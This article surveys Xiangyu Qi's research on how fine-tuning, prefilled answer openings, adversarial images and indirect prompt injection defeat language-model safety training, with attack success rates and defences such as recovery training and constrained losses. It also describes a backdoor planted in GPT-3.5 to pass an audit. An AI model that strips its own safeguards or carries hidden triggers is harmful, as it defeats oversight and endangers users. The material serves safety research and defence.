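# Xiangyu Qi's research on how fine-tuning and shallow alignment undo model safety

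## Who Xiangyu Qi is and what the research set out to test

Xiangyu Qi is a researcher at OpenAI who studies how the safety training of large language models fails. These models are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before release, developers usually train them to refuse harmful requests. Qi is the first author of three papers on how easily that training can be undone. The earliest, from 2023, showed that a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals. A 2024 paper traced much of the weakness to safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. In another 2024 paper, Qi and co-authors re-tested safeguards meant to survive the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. All three papers bear on the policy question of how much safety a developer can promise for a model that anyone may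 download and alter.

Qi earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Zhejiang University in June 2021 and went on to a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton, where Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson advised him. In the third year of his doctorate, he wrote on his personal page that his research aimed to find the basic vulnerabilities of machine learning systems and devise defences against them. A Princeton fellowship and a Superalignment grant from OpenAI supported the work, according to *Xiangyu Qi*, a Princeton University profile from those years. O'Regan (2025) reported in *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, a Princeton news article, that Qi had moved to OpenAI by May 2025. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff working on making language models robust.

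### Training and release of language models

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model writes fluently, but it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or decline dangerous ones. The developer therefore aligns it by training it further towards the behaviour people want. Two methods were standard when Qi wrote the three papers. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to imitate human preferences between answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Safety alignment is the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any method that makes an aligned model comply with them.

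Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own customer-service records, for instance. Each example consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions from the operator), a user message *u* and a desired answer *a*. If θ stands for the model's current weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that minimises the sum, over all examples, of

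−log p(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ).

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the desired answers become likely. Nothing in the formula preserves what the model learned earlier, including its refusals.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on how it is released. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2. Users can reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, only through its maker's service. Some makers also sell a fine-tuning API. The customer uploads examples, the maker trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without holding its weights. The maker can screen the examples and cut off a customer who misuses the copy, but it can do neither after an open release. OpenAI warns in the *gpt-oss model card*, which covers its own open-weight models, that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and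 that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

### From backdoors to jailbreaks

Qi came to language models from adversarial machine learning, the study of how an attacker can make a trained system misbehave. His first publication listed in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Xiangyu Qi*) is a 2020 survey of certified robustness, which covers methods that prove a network's output will hold steady under small changes to its input. A 2021 paper at the ICML conference presented a "knowledge enhanced" defence against several kinds of attack. Bo Li, with whom Qi also worked as a research intern, co-authored both.

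The next papers dealt mostly with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. At CVPR 2022, a computer vision conference, Qi and co-authors presented an attack that plants a backdoor in a trained network by overwriting a small part of it. The attack assumes that an attacker can change a finished model's weights, as does the later work on open-weight models. Many defences assume that poisoned training samples look different from clean ones inside the network. According to Qi's summary of an ICLR 2023 paper, the team designed poison that suppresses this difference. The 2024 re-test of safeguards also examined what happens when an attacker departs from the defender's assumptions. Qi worked on defence too, and at USENIX Security 2023 published a method for detecting poisoned samples. An ICML 2023 paper led by Tong Wu examined the risks of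 test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to the data it receives in use.

Qi's first study of language models, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), used images to attack three models that accept both images and text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to an image push the model towards a given output. This search is harder with text, which is made of discrete units. The team adjusted a single image until it made the model more likely to produce a small collection of hateful sentences. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. For comparison, they repeated the test with a string of text optimised for the same purpose.

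| Type of request | Harmful answers, ordinary image | Harmful answers, adversarial image | Harmful answers, adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The effect was surprisingly broad. The image made the model more likely to produce disinformation and advice on committing crimes, even though the hateful sentences contained neither.

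MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it answered about half the requests for disinformation and violence even with an ordinary picture. LLaVA was a more telling test because the version used ran on Llama 2's chat model, which Meta had aligned with human feedback. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, an adversarial image made using LLaVA's own weights raised its share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%. Images made on the other two models raised LLaVA's share only to 17.9% and 20.6%, so an attacker without the weights did much worse. Adding noise to the picture and then restoring it with an image-generating model brought MiniGPT-4's toxicity back to about its ordinary level in most tests, though the team warned that an attacker who planned for this defence might still get through.

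They likened the attack to prompt tuning, which adjusts a model's input instead of its weights to get much the same effect as fine-tuning. If a few hateful sentences could weaken a model's refusals in general through an image, training the weights directly seemed likely to do at least as much. The fine-tuning study tested this four months later.

### Safety and security

Some critics doubt that jailbreaks matter, because the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken chatbot gives are naive and impractical. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, replied that the dispute mixes two standards. Safety, in their usage, means preventing a system from doing harm, mostly accidental, to the world, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Security means protecting the system from someone trying to subvert it, such as an attacker who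 slips corrupted examples into its training data.

An engineer concerned with accidents can estimate how often each fault occurs and reduce the average loss over a fixed range of situations. But attackers choose situations deliberately, and may trigger a fault every time even if ordinary use triggers it only once in a million times. Security is therefore a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can cause.

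On this view, alignment that stops plain harmful requests is a real gain in safety even if jailbreaks defeat it. A broken guardrail is a security failure even when the resulting answer is harmless. The authors acknowledge that this second claim depends on a forecast that models will become capable enough for a broken guardrail to do serious damage. They advise testers to state their threat model, meaning what the attacker wants and can do. They also note that Meta's report on Llama 2 uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

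The line between the two is not sharp. People who goad a chatbot out of curiosity are hardly attackers, but their inputs can have the same effect as an attack. The two aims can also conflict, since training a model to withstand attacks often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A later paper, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), also treats the fields as distinct and calls for managing both within one framework. Qi's fine-tuning study had already covered both attackers who want the refusals gone and ordinary customers who remove them by accident.

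At OpenAI, Qi co-authored *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI developers and government institutes. Participants attacked agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a code editor. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also keep its final reply from revealing the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

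Successful attacks kept rising in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so even a 0.5% success rate offers little protection against someone who can try thousands of times. Entrants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The paper therefore treats its figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

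### Measuring refusals

Qi's work on alignment uses two sets of harmful requests to measure how often a model complies. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, based the first set, HEx-PHI, on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their policies. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. The model under test answers each request, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, is given the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide and grades the answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5. When the model is under attack, this figure is usually called the attack success rate.

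The cut-off is strict enough that an answer scoring 4 doesn't count toward the rate, which is one reason to read the rate beside the average score that the team also reports. The team checked GPT-4's grades against those of human raters. The grade depends on whether an answer violates the policy, and a 5 doesn't show that the instructions would work, so the critics' complaint about impractical bomb recipes applies to these numbers too.

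The second set came eight months later. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that ten existing collections of harmful requests covered topics unevenly, with about three times as many requests on fraud as on self-harm. Their own set has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics. They also rewrote every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive framing and other languages, which added 8,800 more. Each answer is scored as either compliance or refusal. An answer that opens with an apology and then gives real help counts as compliance, and one that opens agreeably but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal. This matters for Qi's work on the first few tokens, where the opening of an answer may not match its content.

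To find a cheaper judge than GPT-4, the team collected more than 7,000 human judgments and fine-tuned small models on them. The best of these agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as much larger models did. Of the more than 50 models the team tested, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 refused the most, while Mistral's models complied far more often. Just rewording the requests could noticeably change a model's result. A high compliance rate is not always a fault, because some of the topics are contested. For example, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice, which many developers would be happy for a model to give. The team kept the topics separate so that users of the benchmark can ignore those they consider acceptable.

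## A few training examples can remove a model's refusals

In October 2023 Qi and colleagues released a study of fine-tuning, which they presented the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Developers had worked to make models refuse harmful requests from people who could only type prompts. The team wanted to know whether models would still refuse once users could also train them. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small version of Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through its API.

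In their threat model, the attacker chooses only the training examples and otherwise uses the vendor's default fine-tuning procedure, so the same attack applies to closed and open-weight models.

### Three levels of risk

The most direct attack fine-tuned the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Training on ten such examples cost less than $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The team kept the training requests separate from the test requests, so the model had not simply memorised answers. It now helped with kinds of harm that the examples never covered.

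For a less obvious attack, the team wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but taught the model to put obedience first and to open its answers by agreeing. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. In the last test, which involved no attacker, the team fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs images with text.

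| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

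The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the team used before and after training. The obedience figures are the highest from several training lengths, and GPT-3.5's rate was only 7.3% in the shortest run in the paper's table. The harmless datasets weakened safety much less than the attacks did. Training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5's average score from 1.29 to 2.47 on the five-point scale, and safety declined more in some categories of harm than in others.

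The fine-tuned models still worked well on ordinary tasks and did slightly better on a few. The team suggested two reasons why harmless data might weaken refusals. A model may forget earlier training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless.

Both models are now obsolete, so these percentages are historical, but the attack also worked on a stronger model. In 2024, a team led by Zhan removed GPT-4's guardrails with 340 examples, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

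### Screening, safety examples and audits

Qi and colleagues tried three remedies, beginning with screening the training data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 openly harmful requests and 21 of the answers. Two other filters, Perspective API and Detoxify, flagged no more than six requests and 27 answers. OpenAI's check on fine-tuning data stopped none of the 100 examples. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 the worst possible score, which showed that far better screening was already feasible. But neither GPT-4 nor any of the filters flagged the ten obedience examples.

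A content filter finds nothing harmful in a dataset like Alpaca. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) therefore proposes scoring each training example for the risk it poses to the model's safety, however innocent the text looks.

The second remedy was to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the obedience attack, adding ten cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. Safety examples helped less with Alpaca, where 500 lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7% and 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. None of these models became as safe as the original. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the remedy works well only when the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is within a narrow range.

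A provider could also audit the finished model and withhold it if it fails. To test this, the team planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5. The model answered 4.2% of the test requests harmfully, close to the original model's 1.8%, which would look reassuring in an audit. When the team added the secret trigger to the same requests, the rate rose to 63.3%. An audit can still catch a customer who weakened a model by accident, since that customer has hidden nothing.

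Qi then co-authored *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that the provider use a backdoor as a defence. The provider puts a secret string of random text before the system prompt *s* in a few safety examples and adds these to the customer's data. The fine-tuning formula given earlier is otherwise unchanged. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests when the string is present. When the customer later uses the model, the provider silently puts the string in front of every input. The string has to be hard to guess, because a customer who knew it could train the model to ignore it.

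The team tested the method, known as BackdoorAlign, against 100 openly harmful examples. It needed as few as 11 safety examples.

| Attack success rate | Original model | After attack, no defence | With 11 ordinary safety examples | With 11 examples carrying the secret string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

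These rates count every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase, so they are not comparable with the GPT-4 grades in the 2023 study. The defence restored Llama-2's safety almost completely and GPT-3.5's only in part, with little effect on general ability. It requires a provider who controls both the training and the use of the model, because someone who holds the weights can leave the string out.

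*BEEAR* deals with the opposite problem, a backdoor that someone else has planted. Qi did not co-write it, but Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia from the 2023 team did. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed that very different triggers all shift a model's internal state in a roughly uniform direction. Their method searches for a shift that produces unwanted behaviour, trains the model to behave safely despite it, and repeats the two steps. The defender needs the weights and examples of good and bad behaviour, but doesn't need to know the trigger. On models that an attacker had corrupted during training from human feedback, the method cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to under 1%. The eight test cases also included backdoors like those in the 2023 study.

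Many of these defences minimise a weighted average of the customer's training loss and a safety loss. That average can be good even when the model fails on particular requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead limits how often safety may get worse and improves the model's performance within that limit. In its experiments, this approach led to fewer safety regressions than minimising the weighted average.

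### Closed models that customers can train

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication and warned readers that the company might later add protections. They also restricted access to their test requests, because some of the jailbroken models' answers contained what looked like real links to malicious websites. OpenAI was still screening customers' data in 2025, when Fraser and colleagues wrote that its checks for GPT-4o targeted explicitly harmful examples and that an attacker could get around such checks with ordinary data.

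The team took its findings to policymakers through Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Peter Henderson wrote in *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) that removing the safeguards had taken similar money and effort on the closed model and the open one. The full team expanded on this in a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). By then OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. In the brief, the team argues that a fine-tuning API brings a closed model's risks closer to those of an open one. They advise policymakers to focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, and to give less weight to whether a model is open or closed.

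The argument fits what the team found in 2023, when OpenAI's checks did not stop the attacks. It is weaker when a provider uses its defences, which include adding safety examples, choosing the training settings, testing the result and withdrawing the model afterwards. The 2023 paper notes that some remedies may work better for closed models. How far a fine-tuning API narrows the gap therefore depends on the provider's safeguards.

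### Whether harmless training has to weaken safety

The finding about harmless data has drawn the most dispute. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame poor training settings for most of the damage. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Dolly, it failed to refuse 15.96% of harmful requests. A better learning rate, batch size and related settings lowered this to 4.62%. Also keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to its aligned starting point, lowered it to 2.70%. With Alpaca, the same steps lowered the rate from 18.46% to 8.08% and then 3.08%. Fine-tuning on a third dataset, ORCA, did almost no harm even without these steps.

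Qi and colleagues had also found that larger training steps and smaller batches worsened the damage. But their main Llama-2 runs on harmless data used the officially recommended settings, so a developer could make a model less safe without doing anything reckless. The two sets of percentages also measure different things, since Kim's team looked for refusal phrases. Careful settings helped much less on disguised requests, where the share of harmful answers fell from 57.50% to 48.85%, and to 37.25% with averaging. A provider can impose such settings on its customers, but not on an attacker who has the weights.

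*Objective Matters* (2026) compares six training objectives on the same data and model, and finds that how much safety is lost depends on how the objective structures what the model learns. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers. This reduced safety far less than training on the original answers, which suggests that unfamiliar content or format causes most of the loss.

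Pin-Yu Chen, a co-author of the 2023 study, has worked on the argument that some loss of safety is unavoidable. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how well fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding a capability. The limits depend partly on how similar the training data are to the safety data. This is compatible with Kim's results, because an unavoidable trade-off can still be small when the developer trains carefully.

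Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make a stronger claim: under certain conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. Earlier work suggested that safety depends on a small number of directions in which the weights can move. A random change to billions of weights would barely touch those directions, so harmless training ought to be safe. The paper explains the damage by the curved path that training takes. Let θ* be the aligned model's weights and *g* the gradient of the fine-tuning loss there, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest. After a short training time *t*,

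θ(*t*) − θ* ≈ −*t g* + (*t*²/2)(∇*g*) *g*.

If *g* almost entirely misses the sensitive directions, the first term does little harm. The second term describes how the gradient turns as the weights move, and it can move the model in the sensitive directions by a distance that grows as *t*². Alignment loss grows with the square of that distance, or as *t*⁴, so the damage starts slowly and then seems sudden.

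The team proves this as a lower bound for early training, given three conditions:

- Safety is concentrated in a few sensitive directions.
- The first training step nearly misses those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights towards them with at least a certain strength.

The proof also assumes that the starting model is already optimal at the safety behaviour, though the team says a weaker assumption would be enough. It treats training as a smooth flow, whereas real training takes separate, noisy steps. "Alignment loss" here means how far the model's answer probabilities on safety data move from the original model's, so the rate of harmful answers may not follow the same curve. Openly harmful data can push the model in the sensitive directions from the start, and the loss then grows with *t*².

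Experiments on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models support parts of the theory. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. When the team trained all the weights, the overlap between the weight changes and those directions mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones. It distinguished them poorly with LoRA, which uses less computation by training a small add-on to the weights. The team did not measure the curvature condition, because that would take too much computation, or check the fourth-power growth. They have shown how harmless data could damage safety, but not that ordinary fine-tuning usually meets their conditions.

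### Newer measurements

How much safety a model loses also depends on how researchers measure it. Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, evaluated 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models on SORRY-Bench. Harmless training made the models more compliant in every case. But changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, could move one Llama model's score from 0.73 to 0.82. A gap of a few points between single runs, such as Llama-2's 16.1% on Alpaca and 12.1% on Dolly, may therefore mean little. The jumps of 50 points or more in the 2023 attacks are far too large for such variation to explain.

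The newest comparable figures for harmless training come from a follow-up at the same institution, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four models on tasks with checkable answers and kept the most accurate version of each, as a developer would. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests and had Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety classifier, judge the answers.

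| Share of answers judged harmful | Before training | Maths problems | Science questions with reasoning | One-letter multiple choice | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.39% | 11.23% | 10.76% | 10.65% | 17.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.11% | 6.93% | 3.62% | 6.51% | 7.78% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.01% | 8.46% | 14.15% | 48.74% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.80% | 7.03% | 5.71% | 35.76% | 7.10% |

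Most of the changes are small, and Qwen3 4B usually became safer. The two very high figures are misleading because models trained to reply with one letter also did so when asked for something harmful, and Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The choice of test requests could also reverse a result. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of requests.

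Defences also gave uneven results. SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes after training to protect safety. On Llama 3.1 8B with maths problems, its most accurate version cut harmful answers from 6.93% to 3.18% and lost less than one point of accuracy. With science questions, it lost about four points of accuracy, and harmful answers rose from 3.62% to 6.72%.

These results suggest that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, though developers still have to test each model. They don't show that models can withstand deliberate attacks. Springer and colleagues found that training on openly harmful examples still made the newer Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models less safe, and that datasets of bad medical advice and risky financial advice did comparable damage.

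### Erased or masked

If fine-tuning only hides a model's refusals, a developer might be able to restore them with little effort. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden refusals in two small DeepSeek-R1 models, which had extra training to reason in long written steps. The models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in one benchmark. A prompting method that didn't change the weights cut these rates to 17% and 23%, but accuracy on maths problems fell by 11 points in both models.

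The team then switched off the neurons most closely tied to reasoning, and the models refused much more often. Switching off a random 20% of neurons didn't have this effect. They concluded that reasoning had masked the safety behaviour without removing it. Their fix, SafeReAct, trains a small add-on to make the full model process harmful requests more like the model with its reasoning neurons switched off. In their tests, it restored refusals and preserved reasoning.

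However, the team says the DeepSeek models were not built from safety-aligned ones, so the experiment can't show whether a carefully aligned model's refusals survive an attack like those of 2023. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* gives more general support for masking. It reports that fine-tuned models keep the overall shape of their loss on harmful content, which suggests that safety behaviour has moved to less influential parts of the model. Such repairs could help a developer who weakened a model by accident, but an attacker who wanted the refusals gone would have no reason to use them.

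## Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, a weakness they call shallow safety alignment. The paper first appeared in June 2024, and ICLR (2025) later gave it one of three Outstanding Paper awards.

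### Evidence from the opening words

Aligned models tend to refuse in the same few phrases. On the HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The team began the answers of the base models (the pretrained versions before alignment) with openings like these and let the models finish.

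| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned this pattern. Alignment can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to start its responses with a refusal.

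To see whether real models had taken this shortcut, the team used KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If P and Q are two models' probabilities for the next token *v*, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*v*) log [P(*v*) / Q(*v*)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In plain words, it is how much more likely the first model makes a token than the second does (on a log scale), averaged over the tokens the first model would choose. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If only two tokens were possible, and one model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gave 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76.

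The team took harmful answers from the GPT-3.5 model they had jailbroken in the 2023 study and compared how the aligned and base models predicted each token. The two models' predictions diverged strongly for the first few tokens but were close further into the answers.

The team also tested behaviour, because KL divergence doesn't show whether a difference makes a model safer. They supplied the opening of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue it. The attack success rate rose from zero to 42.1% with five tokens supplied and to 57.0% with 40. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) later ran the same kind of test on 100 harmful requests and also concluded that alignment at the start of an answer is not enough.

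Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the answer a probability of 0.9 once that token is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so it would appear less than once in a thousand tries, and the model would pass most tests. But if someone gets the first token in place, the model will complete the harmful answer 90% of the time.

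Some services let a user supply that token. An attacker can also search for text that makes the model start by agreeing, or sample many answers until one starts without a refusal. Qi and colleagues connect all these attacks to shallow alignment but don't claim it explains every jailbreak.

### What fine-tuning changes

The same probabilities may explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. The fine-tuning loss for each token is −log of its probability, or about 6.9 for a probability of 0.001 and 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. Training on a harmful answer therefore changes the model's predictions most for the opening tokens, where the loss is highest.

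When the team fine-tuned Llama-2 on the 100 openly harmful examples from the 2023 study, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data also caused large updates at the start of the response, for a different reason. An aligned model usually begins an ordinary answer with a friendly phrase, but many datasets go straight to the answer. The team suspects that correcting this habit also disrupts refusals. When they trained Llama-2 to summarise conversations, attack success reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. This early jump differs from the slow start that Springer and colleagues derive, perhaps because changes to the opening affect refusals directly. Their derivation assumes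 no such direct effect.

In another set of runs, the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This change alone cut attack success after the summarising task from 23.4% to 3.8%, with no loss in summary quality. The result supports Kim and colleagues' view that poor training settings cause most of the damage from harmless data. The gradual increase gave no protection against openly harmful examples, which still raised attack success to 89.4%.

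### Why ordinary training goes no deeper

Qi and colleagues blame the data that models learn from. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers that the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening. In the example above, the harmful first token would appear about once in a thousand answers, so training could almost never penalise what follows.

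A later paper, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), adds that even the refusals in the training data teach a model little beyond their opening. Language models tend to continue as they began, so after "I cannot", a base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal. The paper derives that gradients at later positions are therefore small, and that training mainly changes the model's predictions at early positions.

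In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also argue that training signals weaken over the course of an answer, because early tokens influence every later prediction and late tokens influence only a few. They count the tokens that the base model rates as more likely than the aligned model does, and treat them as a sign of unfinished training. Most of the common ones are punctuation and formatting.

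The count is weak evidence by itself. Probabilities sum to one, so any two models that differ will have such tokens. Stronger evidence comes from penalising these tokens as Llama 3.1 8B wrote its answers, which cut the success rate of attacks that supply the start of an answer from 47.5% to 0.2% and had little effect on most general benchmarks.

### Teaching a model to recover

To deepen alignment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on recovery examples, in which an answer starts to comply with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. Let *x* be the request, *h* a harmful answer and *r* a refusal. The training minimises

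−log p(*r* | *x*, *h*≤k),

where *h*≤k means the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise the team drew it at random from 1 to 100. They used 256 harmful requests and mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own original answers, so that it would keep its other abilities.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after recovery training |
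|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples at varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request presented as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

General ability hardly changed. The gains were largest against supplied openings, the attack that the training imitates. They also depended on how much of a harmful answer the training examples included. When the examples contained at most five harmful tokens, attacks that supplied five tokens succeeded 3.0% of the time, and attacks that supplied 40 succeeded 41.8% of the time.

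Recovery training offered limited protection against harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 55.2% for the recovery-trained model, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

On Llama-2, the training method that Bach and colleagues propose did about as well as recovery examples. Supplied openings succeeded 0.5% of the time with their method and 0.8% with recovery examples. Newer models were harder to protect. Their method cut the success rate of supplied openings from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

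*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of training. Across three models, its method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and the effect was still clear between 20 and 100 tokens into the answer.

### Protecting the first five tokens

Shallow alignment can also help a defender, as *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out, because there is less to protect. Qi and colleagues designed a constrained loss that lets a customer change most of an answer freely but holds the opening close to the aligned model's. For the token at position *t*, the loss is

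−(2/βₜ) log σ(−βₜΔₜ).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and Δₜ is the aligned model's log-probability for the token minus the fine-tuned model's. The constant βₜ sets how tight the constraint is. The gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by the weight 2σ(βₜΔₜ).

When training begins, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, Δ becomes negative and the weight shrinks. At Δ = −2, the token is about 7.4 times as likely as it was in the aligned model. The weight is then 0.04 for β = 2, which nearly stops training on that token, and 0.90 for β = 0.1, which barely slows it. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

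They tested the loss against three attacks from the 2023 study.

| Attack success after fine-tuning | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained loss | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedience examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with its trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

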